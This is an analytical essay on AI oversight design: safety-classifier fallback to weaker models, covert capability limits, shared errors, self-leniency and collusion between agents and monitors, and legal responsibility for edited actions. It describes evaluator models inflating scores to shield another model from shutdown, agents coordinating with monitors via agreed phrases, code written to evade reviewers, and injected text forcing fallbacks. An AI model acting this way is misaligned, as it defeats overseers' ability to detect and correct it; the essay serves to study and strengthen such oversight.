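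Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it launched Fable 5. It says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it released the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was a delay of weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. By the company's own later standard, most of the original fallbacks were unnecessary, unless the new classifier also misses more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches those. Biologists working on drug design or viruses still get the weaker model.

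Anthropic could tolerate so many errors because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) argues that a reply from Opus is far better than a refusal from Fable. This is plausible for a single question but less clear for an agent's long task, because the same announcement says Fable's lead over other models grows with the length and complexity of the work. Anthropic's announcements report how often the switch happens but not how well Opus completes the tasks it takes over.

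An agent can also trigger the switch through something it reads, even if the user types nothing unusual. Anthropic says the Fable checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so an attacker could in principle force an agent onto the weaker model by planting alarming text on a web page.

#### Whether users know

Anthropic's own apps notify the user when the model has changed and label the reply with the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the app pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, switching is off until they set it up. Until then, a blocked request returns a status code that normally means success and a reason for stopping. An agent whose software ignores that reason might treat the missing answer as a finished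 step.

At first, OpenAI notified users of rerouting only in a test version of the Codex command-line tool, although developers could see in their request logs which model had responded. OpenAI promised to add notices to its other products within days.

The notice can also fail to reach people who use the model through another company's product. In a forum thread titled *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user suspected that some runs were going to Opus but could see no sign of it. The reply confirmed that Cursor's editor still showed the request as Fable 5 and that only the usage records showed the switch.

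The loudest complaints were about a safeguard whose effects were hidden from users. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that the model would give weaker help with some work on developing advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. No other model took over, so this wasn't substitution, but users could get a weaker answer under the stronger model's name. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

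In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore takes longer to make robust. A hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Giving a critique to a possibly hostile agent involves a similar trade-off. But hiding the safeguard also leaves an honest user with a poor answer and no reason to distrust it, and users can't report a false positive they never notice.

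Switching to a substitute makes a model harder to assess, even when the switch is visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answers some of the prompts in a test, the score partly measures Opus 4.8.

### When a substitute is good enough

Auto GCAS only has to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. A few seconds of climbing helps with that wherever the pilot was going, and the pilot then takes over again. But a weaker language model has to infer what the user wanted, what the agent has already done and which parts of that work are sound. In Anthropic's apps, it also stays in use until the user switches back. Even then, the flagged request may still be in the conversation and trigger the safeguard again.

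Pilots can turn off Auto GCAS, which makes sense because they want to avoid the ground as much as its designers do. But an AI company may be protecting other people from the user, so the block remains even if the user turns off automatic switching. Anthropic and OpenAI instead relax some safeguards for people whose identity or work they have verified.

Engineers can test a pull-up thousands of times, but no one can test a weaker model on every half-finished task it might inherit. It may therefore be better to stop and wait for a person. Suppose the finished task is worth V and waiting costs D. The weaker model finishes the task properly with probability w, and with probability h it does serious harm that costs H. If a failed attempt is worth nothing and a person would eventually finish the job, handing over beats stopping only when

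D > (1 − w)V + hH

As an invented example, suppose a report is worth 100, the weaker model succeeds 70% of the time, and there is a 1% chance of a leak that does 1,000 worth of harm. The right-hand side is then 30 for failure plus 10 for the leak, so waiting would have to reduce the report's value by more than 40% before the weaker model became the better choice. A clinic survey can usually wait until the morning. The weaker model is better suited to answering a student's biology question, because a mistake does little harm and the student can ask again.

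A fixed stop is therefore better when the next steps are irreversible, when a person can take over soon, or when the weaker model would have to build on work that the monitor has flagged. A weaker model is better for short, self-contained requests, and for long tasks when nobody is available to take over and its mistakes would be easy to undo.

Stopping is safe only if nothing gets worse while the system waits. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers may have it fly in circles instead. An agent halfway through moving a database also needs a fallback, such as a tested script that restores the old copy before the agent stops. The system also needs a list of moments when the stop must not trigger, just as Auto GCAS must not act during refuelling.

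Designers can use both kinds of substitute together. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems in which an unverified backup controller proposes recoveries, and the software simulates each one and accepts it only if it ends in a safe state. If the backup finds nothing acceptable, the machine follows the last plan that passed. The simulations require a good model of the machine. Nobody has such a model for an office's files and website, so an agent's monitor could offer only a weaker check. In the clinic example, the weaker model could write a summary of the survey and submit it to the monitor. If the monitor flagged that as well, the system would save a private draft and notify the office.

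## Tests of shared errors and collusion between monitor and agent

Whichever model writes the action that runs, a monitor still has to detect whether it is unsafe. Most automated monitors are language models, like the agents, and sometimes an agent and its monitor are the same model. This means the two can fail together, for three different reasons.

| Problem | In the clinic example | Evidence that would show it |
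|---|---|---|
| Correlated error: both make a mistake because they are alike | Both treat a table without names as anonymous, although it lists birth dates and postcodes | On cases with known answers, they fail together more often than their separate error rates and the difficulty of the cases predict |
| Leniency towards one's own work | The monitor would flag the appendix in someone else's report but passes it in its own | The verdict changes when only the apparent author changes |
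| Collusion: both act together to get the action through | The agent puts an agreed phrase in the file, and the monitor stays silent | The monitor flags the same action without the phrase and passes it with the phrase |

Whether the cause is correlated error, leniency or collusion, the overseer sees only that the monitor approved a bad action, but the remedies differ. A better monitor, or one less similar to the agent, helps with correlated error. Presenting the action to the monitor differently may be enough to correct leniency. Neither remedy is sure to work against collusion.

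### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of its actions and the monitor generally misses 10% of mistakes. If the monitor misses this agent's mistakes at the same rate, 1% of all actions are undetected mistakes. If it misses half of them because the two models are alike, 5% of all actions are undetected mistakes. The developer might not discover this higher miss rate from an ordinary test, because the monitor could still catch 90% of mistakes collected from other sources.

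Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. Let p₁ be the share of cases the agent gets wrong, p₂ the share in which the monitor would accept the wrong action, and ρ the correlation between the two. Both fail in a share of cases equal to

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 10%, the probability that both errors occur together is 1% + 9% × ρ, so the 5% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

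Gorbett and colleagues measured real correlations by having pairs of models judge the same true and false claims, using 15 open-weight models and five datasets. For simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, those correlations give undetected-mistake rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. Using a monitor from the same family that misses half as many mistakes would lower the rate more than switching families, to 2.9% if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

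Their direct results agree. Two models from the same family both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse (8.9% against 8.4%). Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer learns much more from testing the actual pair than from checking that the models come from different companies.

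Such a test normally requires known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues devised a partial check that doesn't. An evaluator can ask each model separately whether the appendix identifies patients and whether it identifies no patients. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share at least one error, whatever the appendix contains. For the models' text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both had accepted. It can't detect the rest, where both models consistently gave the same wrong answer.

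All of this concerns fixed claims. Errors may correlate more when a monitor judges something the other model wrote.

### How alike models' mistakes are

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared success. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of the form

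similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Only agreement above that level counts as similarity. The paper's version of this measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident each is in its answer.

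The researchers then had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The mistakes of more capable models were also more alike.

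*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in a larger collection of models. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

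A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues point out that a judge also can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. A weak monitor could therefore approve mistakes it shares with a strong agent and flag good actions it doesn't understand.

Adding more monitors helps less than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. To count how many independent votes k judges are worth, Kohli used the formula

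k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would be expected to fail together on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

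The problem might be somewhat less severe for a clear safety rule than it was on these items, because the "right" answer here was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

Results are similar in other subjects, however. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

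### Whether a different reviewer helps

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so some or all of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work.

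Song planted the errors rather than using mistakes Claude had made naturally. A model might easily recognise a planted error and still miss the mistakes it tends to make itself, so the experiment could understate the benefit of a different reviewer. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw outputs, which makes those reviews harder to check.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring mistakes. One model wrote a program for each of 116 competition problems, and a reviewer that couldn't run the code either kept the program or rewrote it.

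| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so it was still useful as a reviewer of its own work. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33, but it was also the better programmer. On Claude's ten failures, the two reviewers did equally well. Some of the repairs may have come from having a second attempt, since the reviewer could write a whole new program.

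Both experiments suggest choosing the most capable reviewer first and a different one second. Even a capable reviewer can be too lenient. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) found that AI code reviewers wrongly accepted far more patches than they wrongly rejected in every setting tested, although unusually strict tests explain part of the result.

### Leniency towards a model's own work

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favoured their own summaries, and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more. This was worrying for anyone who planned to have a model check itself. But a model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better, or because it can't tell which of two answers is wrong.

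Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated four earlier studies of self-preference with an added control. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was the worse one, then replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained after the replacement. With this control, about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

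The rest of the effect varied a lot. On one set of general requests, Gemma 2 9B voted for its own worse answer 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than for the control answers. Llama 3.1 8B did so 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more than for the control answers. Most of what looked like favouritism was therefore closer to a judge failing on questions it couldn't answer, and the obvious remedy for that is a more capable monitor.

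Some newer studies still find self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions too high, and two GPT models did so the most. Weak Qwen models rarely put their own answers first but ranked them higher than outside judges did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger effect when the judge recognised the answer as its own.

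Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rate one another's choices. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion. Labelling a choice as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

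An action's place in the conversation affects a safety monitor's judgment more than a label saying who produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested ten models on the same actions, either presented by a user in a new conversation, placed in the model's own earlier turn, or rated by the model immediately after it produced them. The models tended to rate actions in their own turns as safer and more correct. In one setting, this placement made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code patch that followed an attacker's planted instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was in its own turn.

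The leniency was greatest for bad work, so it made bad work harder to distinguish from good work than a uniform increase in scores would have. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it scored a working patch higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. That fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn, and more reasoning didn't reliably help.

Ordinary tests can miss the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 still separated good patches from bad ones 99% of the time when it rated GPT-5's patches in the same format. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of other models' actions could therefore get excellent results, then much worse ones when the monitor checks its own work.

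Khullar and colleagues found that merely stating who wrote a patch typically changed its average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The shift that Chae and colleagues found, 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, is also small, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Both shifts are far smaller than those that can occur when the action is placed in the model's own turn.

Most of this leniency is easy to avoid by moving the action and the relevant history into a new conversation before asking for a verdict. Codex's monitor for risky actions already works from a separate, shortened transcript. A new conversation doesn't remove correlated errors, because it still uses the same model.

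### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI also uses one underlying model to write code and to review it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer. It checks every pull request inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 external ones a day. It comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written pull requests.

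OpenAI concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code, and the small gap suggests that it still finds real problems there. But the reviewer doesn't comment on mistakes that neither it nor the writer recognises, so those mistakes can't affect either percentage.

A separate test measured recall, the share of known bugs that the reviewer found. Recall was lower on Codex's code than on human code, and it fell faster on Codex's code as the reviewer had less time to think. The known bugs were ones that an earlier review model had flagged and people had confirmed. The test therefore leaves out any bug that the earlier model missed, probably including many that successive models all miss.

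The gap in recall could mean that the reviewer shares Codex's blind spots, or that bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. OpenAI could test which explanation is more likely by having another company's model review the same code. If that model's recall fell by as much, the bugs are probably harder to find, whereas a smaller drop would make shared blind spots the more likely cause.

In a talk, Trębacz (2025) warned that a model could learn to write code that avoids being caught, and that this might happen by default if the reviewer uses the same model. The company watches for it, but Trębacz and colleagues say "there is no clean direct measurement of this". According to the talk, developers have also begun to rely on a clean review as proof that code is safe, which would make any shared blind spot more harmful.

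### Evidence of collusion

There is less evidence of collusion than of correlated error or leniency. The closest case is a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) reports that models in this study, when asked to evaluate another model, sometimes inflated its scores to keep it from being shut down, although nobody had told them to protect it.

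This goes beyond a shared mistake, because the inflated scores served to protect the other model. But it isn't quite collusion between a monitor and an agent. The evaluator acted alone, according to the summary, and was protecting a model from shutdown, not approving an unsafe action. The researchers defined the behaviour by its results and made no claim about the models' motives. A monitor that behaved this way could still let through actions that would get the agent shut down.

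An overseer can easily mistake leniency for collusion. If a monitor approves a bad action by another copy of itself, this may look like cooperation, but Khullar and colleagues produced similar failures in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that such a failure isn't decisive evidence of scheming, and that a model known not to be scheming may still fail this way. The overseer can first show the monitor the same action in a new conversation, with no sign of who wrote it. If the monitor now flags the action, the original conversation or the apparent author was affecting its verdict. To establish collusion, the overseer would still need to find what the two models were coordinating on.

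### How each response changes the risk

A critique lets the monitor send information to the agent. If the agent is honest, this is mostly useful, as the experiments on feedback showed, and adds little to the risk from shared errors. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the monitor misses all the mistakes it shares with the agent, which are half of the agent's mistakes, and catches the rest. It then flags 5% of actions. If the agent retries each of those and is as likely to make a shared mistake as it was the first time, undetected mistakes rise only from 5% to 5.25% of actions.

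*Retrying vs resampling in AI control* reports that explaining a flag to a hostile agent can help it enough to cancel the safety gained. A colluding monitor could go further and use the critique to tell the agent what would pass. This second risk is still hypothetical, but it is a reason to have a person or another model read a sample of critiques.

A monitor that edits an agent's action can insert content that may go unchecked by anyone else. It can also make honest mistakes. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs while trying to improve them. However, *Untrusted AIs can exploit feedback in control protocols* reports that in one test with a hostile agent, a trusted model's own edit was safer than letting the agent act on feedback.

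The danger from a compromised editor is still hypothetical. An attacker whose text misleads a monitor can get a wrong verdict if the monitor can only approve or block, but may be able to choose the action if the monitor can also edit. In the clinic example, a misled editor could add a link to the full patient file to the agent's safe report. A fresh check of the edited action would help, but less if the same model performs it, since it may approve its own mistake.

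Substitution removes the suspect agent from that step, but the substitute usually needs the task history, which the agent has helped to write. If the agent falsely noted that the patients had agreed to publication, an honest substitute may publish their names, and the monitor may read the same notes and approve. The substitute and the monitor would then fail together even if they had no blind spots in common.

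The case for this risk also rests mainly on argument, and the closest evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, reviewing work in a new session rather than the one that produced it made no significant difference. But Song also describes an earlier pilot in which models late in a chain could see the earlier models' conclusions and only confirmed them. Song doesn't rely on that result, and neither test involved a substitute taking over an agent's task.

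An overseer could give the substitute the user's request and the original files but leave out the agent's notes and conclusions. The substitute would then have to redo some of the work, which a weaker model might not be able to do. For the clinic report, the substitute would at least have to look for the patients' consent in the office's own records.

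## Surveys and law on responsibility for a changed action

Suppose the overseer removes the appendix to protect patients' names and publishes the rest of the clinic report, but three names are still on a chart. Asking who is responsible could mean who caused the leak, who deserves blame, who has to pay, or whose job it was to check the chart.

Causation, blame, legal liability and the duty to check are separate questions, and their answers can differ. The agent and the overseer both caused the leak, since either could have prevented it by removing the names. Blame also depends on what each of them knew and could have done. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or a penalty, and a court can sometimes impose it on a company that did nothing blameworthy. The duty to check exists before anything goes wrong, so an overseer who never opened the file would have breached it even if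 the report had been harmless.

Neither EU nor US law lets a victim sue an AI model for harm it causes. Liability falls on a person or an organisation, such as the agent's developer, the office that uses the agent, or the employee who approved the action. If one company supplies both the agent and the monitor, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, a victim has little reason to care which model wrote the harmful line. Which one wrote it matters much more if the office has added its own program to edit the agent's actions.

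| Response | Who chose the content that ran | Who could have stopped it | Who understood it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal edit | Mostly the agent | Overseer | Agent, except for the edited part |
| Full rewrite | Overseer | Overseer | Overseer, often with less context than the agent had |
| Self-revision | Agent, guided by any critique | Monitor, at the second check | Agent |
| Weaker model takes over | Weaker model, using the agent's history | Monitor, if it checks the new action | Possibly nobody in full |
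| Fixed fallback | Programmer, in advance | Nobody at the time | Programmer, but not for this particular case |

When the agent revises its own action, it chooses the content and understands it best, and someone else can still stop the action. If the overseer makes a minimal edit, it releases a file that it mostly didn't write, so the party that settles the content is no longer the one that understands it best. If a weaker model replaces the agent without the user knowing, the user can't properly judge the result.

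### Blame when either driver can override the other

The experiments closest to an overseer's edit are about cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) had people read about a car with a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one. Each driver was a human or a machine, and in every story the car killed a pedestrian. In one version, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

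An overseer who turns a safe action into a harmful one is like the standby driver who swerves, while one who lets a harmful action through is like the driver who does nothing.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, human or machine. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating. When both drivers made mistakes, participants blamed humans more than machines, by about 17 points. They also blamed the machine less when there was a human in the car. In the second study, they rated the machine 75.6 for hitting the pedestrian when the car was fully automated, 59.5 when the machine was driving with a human on standby, and 48.5 when the human was driving with the machine on standby.

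The regression estimates from the first study can be added up to give an expected rating for each kind of standby driver.

| Standby driver | Wrongly overrides a safe driver | Fails to override a dangerous driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 85 | 76 |
| Machine | 83 | 59 |

Doing nothing reduced blame by about 24 points for a machine overseer but only about 9 for a human one. A company that wanted to protect its automated monitor from blame would therefore have a reason not to let it change an agent's action, even where a change would be safer.

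Awad and colleagues retold the story of the failed override as a realistic newspaper article. Humans got 10.7 points more blame than machines in a study of 375 people, but only 2.6 more in a nationally representative US sample of 2,000. The representative sample gives little support to the researchers' worry that juries would go too easy on carmakers, because the gap was small and participants rated both drivers above 65. Whether a driver was the main one or on standby also made almost no difference in that sample.

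These deaths were hypothetical, the mistake was obvious, and the participants knew who had made it. When an email or shell command is flagged, it is rarely as clear whether there was a mistake or who made it.

### Newer experiments on blame

No published survey seems to cover responsibility for an AI agent's action that someone edited, but some recent experiments address parts of the question. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) split the steps of a crime between a human and an AI. In one condition, the AI told the human to make money, and the human independently decided to hack banks. Participants attributed more causality, blame and foresight to whichever of the two did the hacking.

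If this carries over, an agent that revises its action after a critique would bear most of the responsibility, because the critic only sets an aim and the agent decides how to meet it. If an overseer writes and runs a replacement, the overseer would bear most of it instead. But the hacker in this condition both chose the method and carried it out, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

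Whether the critic is a person or a model may not matter much. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed advice from a human or an AI, on a scale where higher scores meant more responsibility for the adviser. For selfish advice, human advisers averaged 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. The difference is probably real (p = 0.036), but it accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in scores.

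People who share a task with an AI may judge themselves differently from how onlookers judge them. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a colleague. After a bad outcome, they divided the responsibility between themselves and their teammate on a slider from 0 to 100. The hypothesis was that people would take more of the responsibility when their teammate was an AI. Meta's reviewers, who felt obliged to vet AI-written fixes, seem to have reacted this way.

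### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect an automated system by absorbing the blame for a failure the operator had little control over. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who were more used to monitoring it than to flying. The plane hit the sea four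 minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

Elish traces part of the problem to US regulations, which make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the software controls. Certification rules also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself then causes a crash, the failure can be attributed only to the pilot.

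Coding agents can put a user in the same position when repeated denials pass the decision to that user. Someone who has been away for an hour may see one unfamiliar command and click "approve", and the record will then show that a human authorised it. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggested that such a click is often weak evidence that the person understood the risk. An overseer's edit can have a similar effect, just as an employee who deletes one appendix may end up as the named editor of a forty-page report.

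The main objection to the crumple zone idea is that it can too easily excuse operators who did cause the accident. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made things worse, and that holding people accountable is reasonable because society can't hold machines to account in the same way. Calling someone a crumple zone assumes they got more blame than their control over the system justified, and an investigator has to establish that for each accident.

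The operator also doesn't always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the accidents became widely known.

A fair judgement of an overseer would therefore depend on whether they had the information, time and authority to do something else. An employee who could open the full report and postpone it by a day has a weaker excuse than one who saw a single command and had to answer at once.

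### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires some of those conditions, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that publishes survey reports probably isn't high-risk.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

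- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

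An overseer can override an output by editing it or blocking it. Article 14 doesn't favour either method, and it doesn't make a person liable for what happens after an override. It requires oversight by people, so an automated monitor could assist them but not replace them.

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market under its own name the "provider". Under Article 25, another organisation takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it is made after release, the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes its intended purpose.

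Editing one action does not modify the system. If an employer rewrites a rejection letter that a recruitment agent is about to send, the agent will still write the next letter in the same way. But if the employer added a permanent program that changed every decision, and it made the agent rank applicants by a criterion that the provider had never assessed, the employer might become the provider under Article 25.

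These duties don't apply yet. The amending Regulation 2026/1744 has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Act's sections on high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose use is on its high-risk list, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

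### Product liability in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage that defects cause, even if they were not careless.

Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they don't, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

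An overseer doesn't become a manufacturer by deleting an appendix, because the agent's software stays the same. The overseer might become one by retraining the agent on thousands of edited actions and putting the new version into service.

Under Article 13, the original manufacturer owes the victim just as much when someone else, such as the overseer, contributed to the damage through an act or omission, although national law may let it recover some of the money from that person. If a defect in the agent caused an injury, the developer couldn't reduce the victim's claim because an employee had clicked "approve", so the law counteracts the moral crumple zone for these claims.

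The Directive would do little for the patients in the clinic example. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes, but not a breach of privacy alone. The patients would more likely have a claim under data protection law, probably against the office that decided to process their data.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules after incidents with AI agents, including harm that systems cause during testing.

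### Proposals in the United States

Three members of the US House of Representatives have drafted the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They released an outline on 19 November that includes civil penalties for violations and would let states adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

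The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder deletes another company's records. Such a rule is meant for cases like this, where nobody intended the harm. Now suppose the overseer flagged the deletion and changed the file path, and the edited command destroyed the records instead. The developer could argue that the model never took the harmful action. A court would have to decide whether the model's "action" means the one it proposed or the one that ran. Langlois and Everitt drew the same distinction for training.

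Other proposals would also put more responsibility on developers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, treats the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Editing one action would not meet that test. Courts applying the bill would also consider a model's human control mechanisms when deciding whether the model is defective, so a developer could be sued for providing a poor way to respond to flags.

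### Whether a rewrite makes the overseer the author

The case for calling the overseer the author is strongest when it rewrites the whole action, because it chooses the content and acts last, often with nobody checking the result. Suppose the overseer replaces the patient table with counts by age group, and one group contains a single patient whom neighbours could identify. The agent did not propose the counts, so the mistake is the overseer's.

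An overseer who makes a minimal edit is the author of only that change. US courts have drawn a similar line for websites that edit users' posts. In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it screened what users wrote. Congress reversed this a year later so that services would not risk liability by moderating. In 2008, a federal appeals court explained in a case against Roommates.com that a site can correct spelling or shorten a post without becoming liable for what the user wrote, but that it creates the libel itself if it deletes the "not" from a statement that somebody did not steal an artwork. These cases concern users' posts, not AI agents, but the principle that editors should answer for the harm their edits add is sensible.

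That principle doesn't excuse an overseer for what it left in. An overseer who notices the names on the chart but leaves the file alone to avoid becoming its author has still decided to publish them. Similarly, participants in the car experiments blamed a human who failed to override almost as much as one who overrode wrongly. US common law generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers, but someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A company that sells monitoring has arguably taken on that job.

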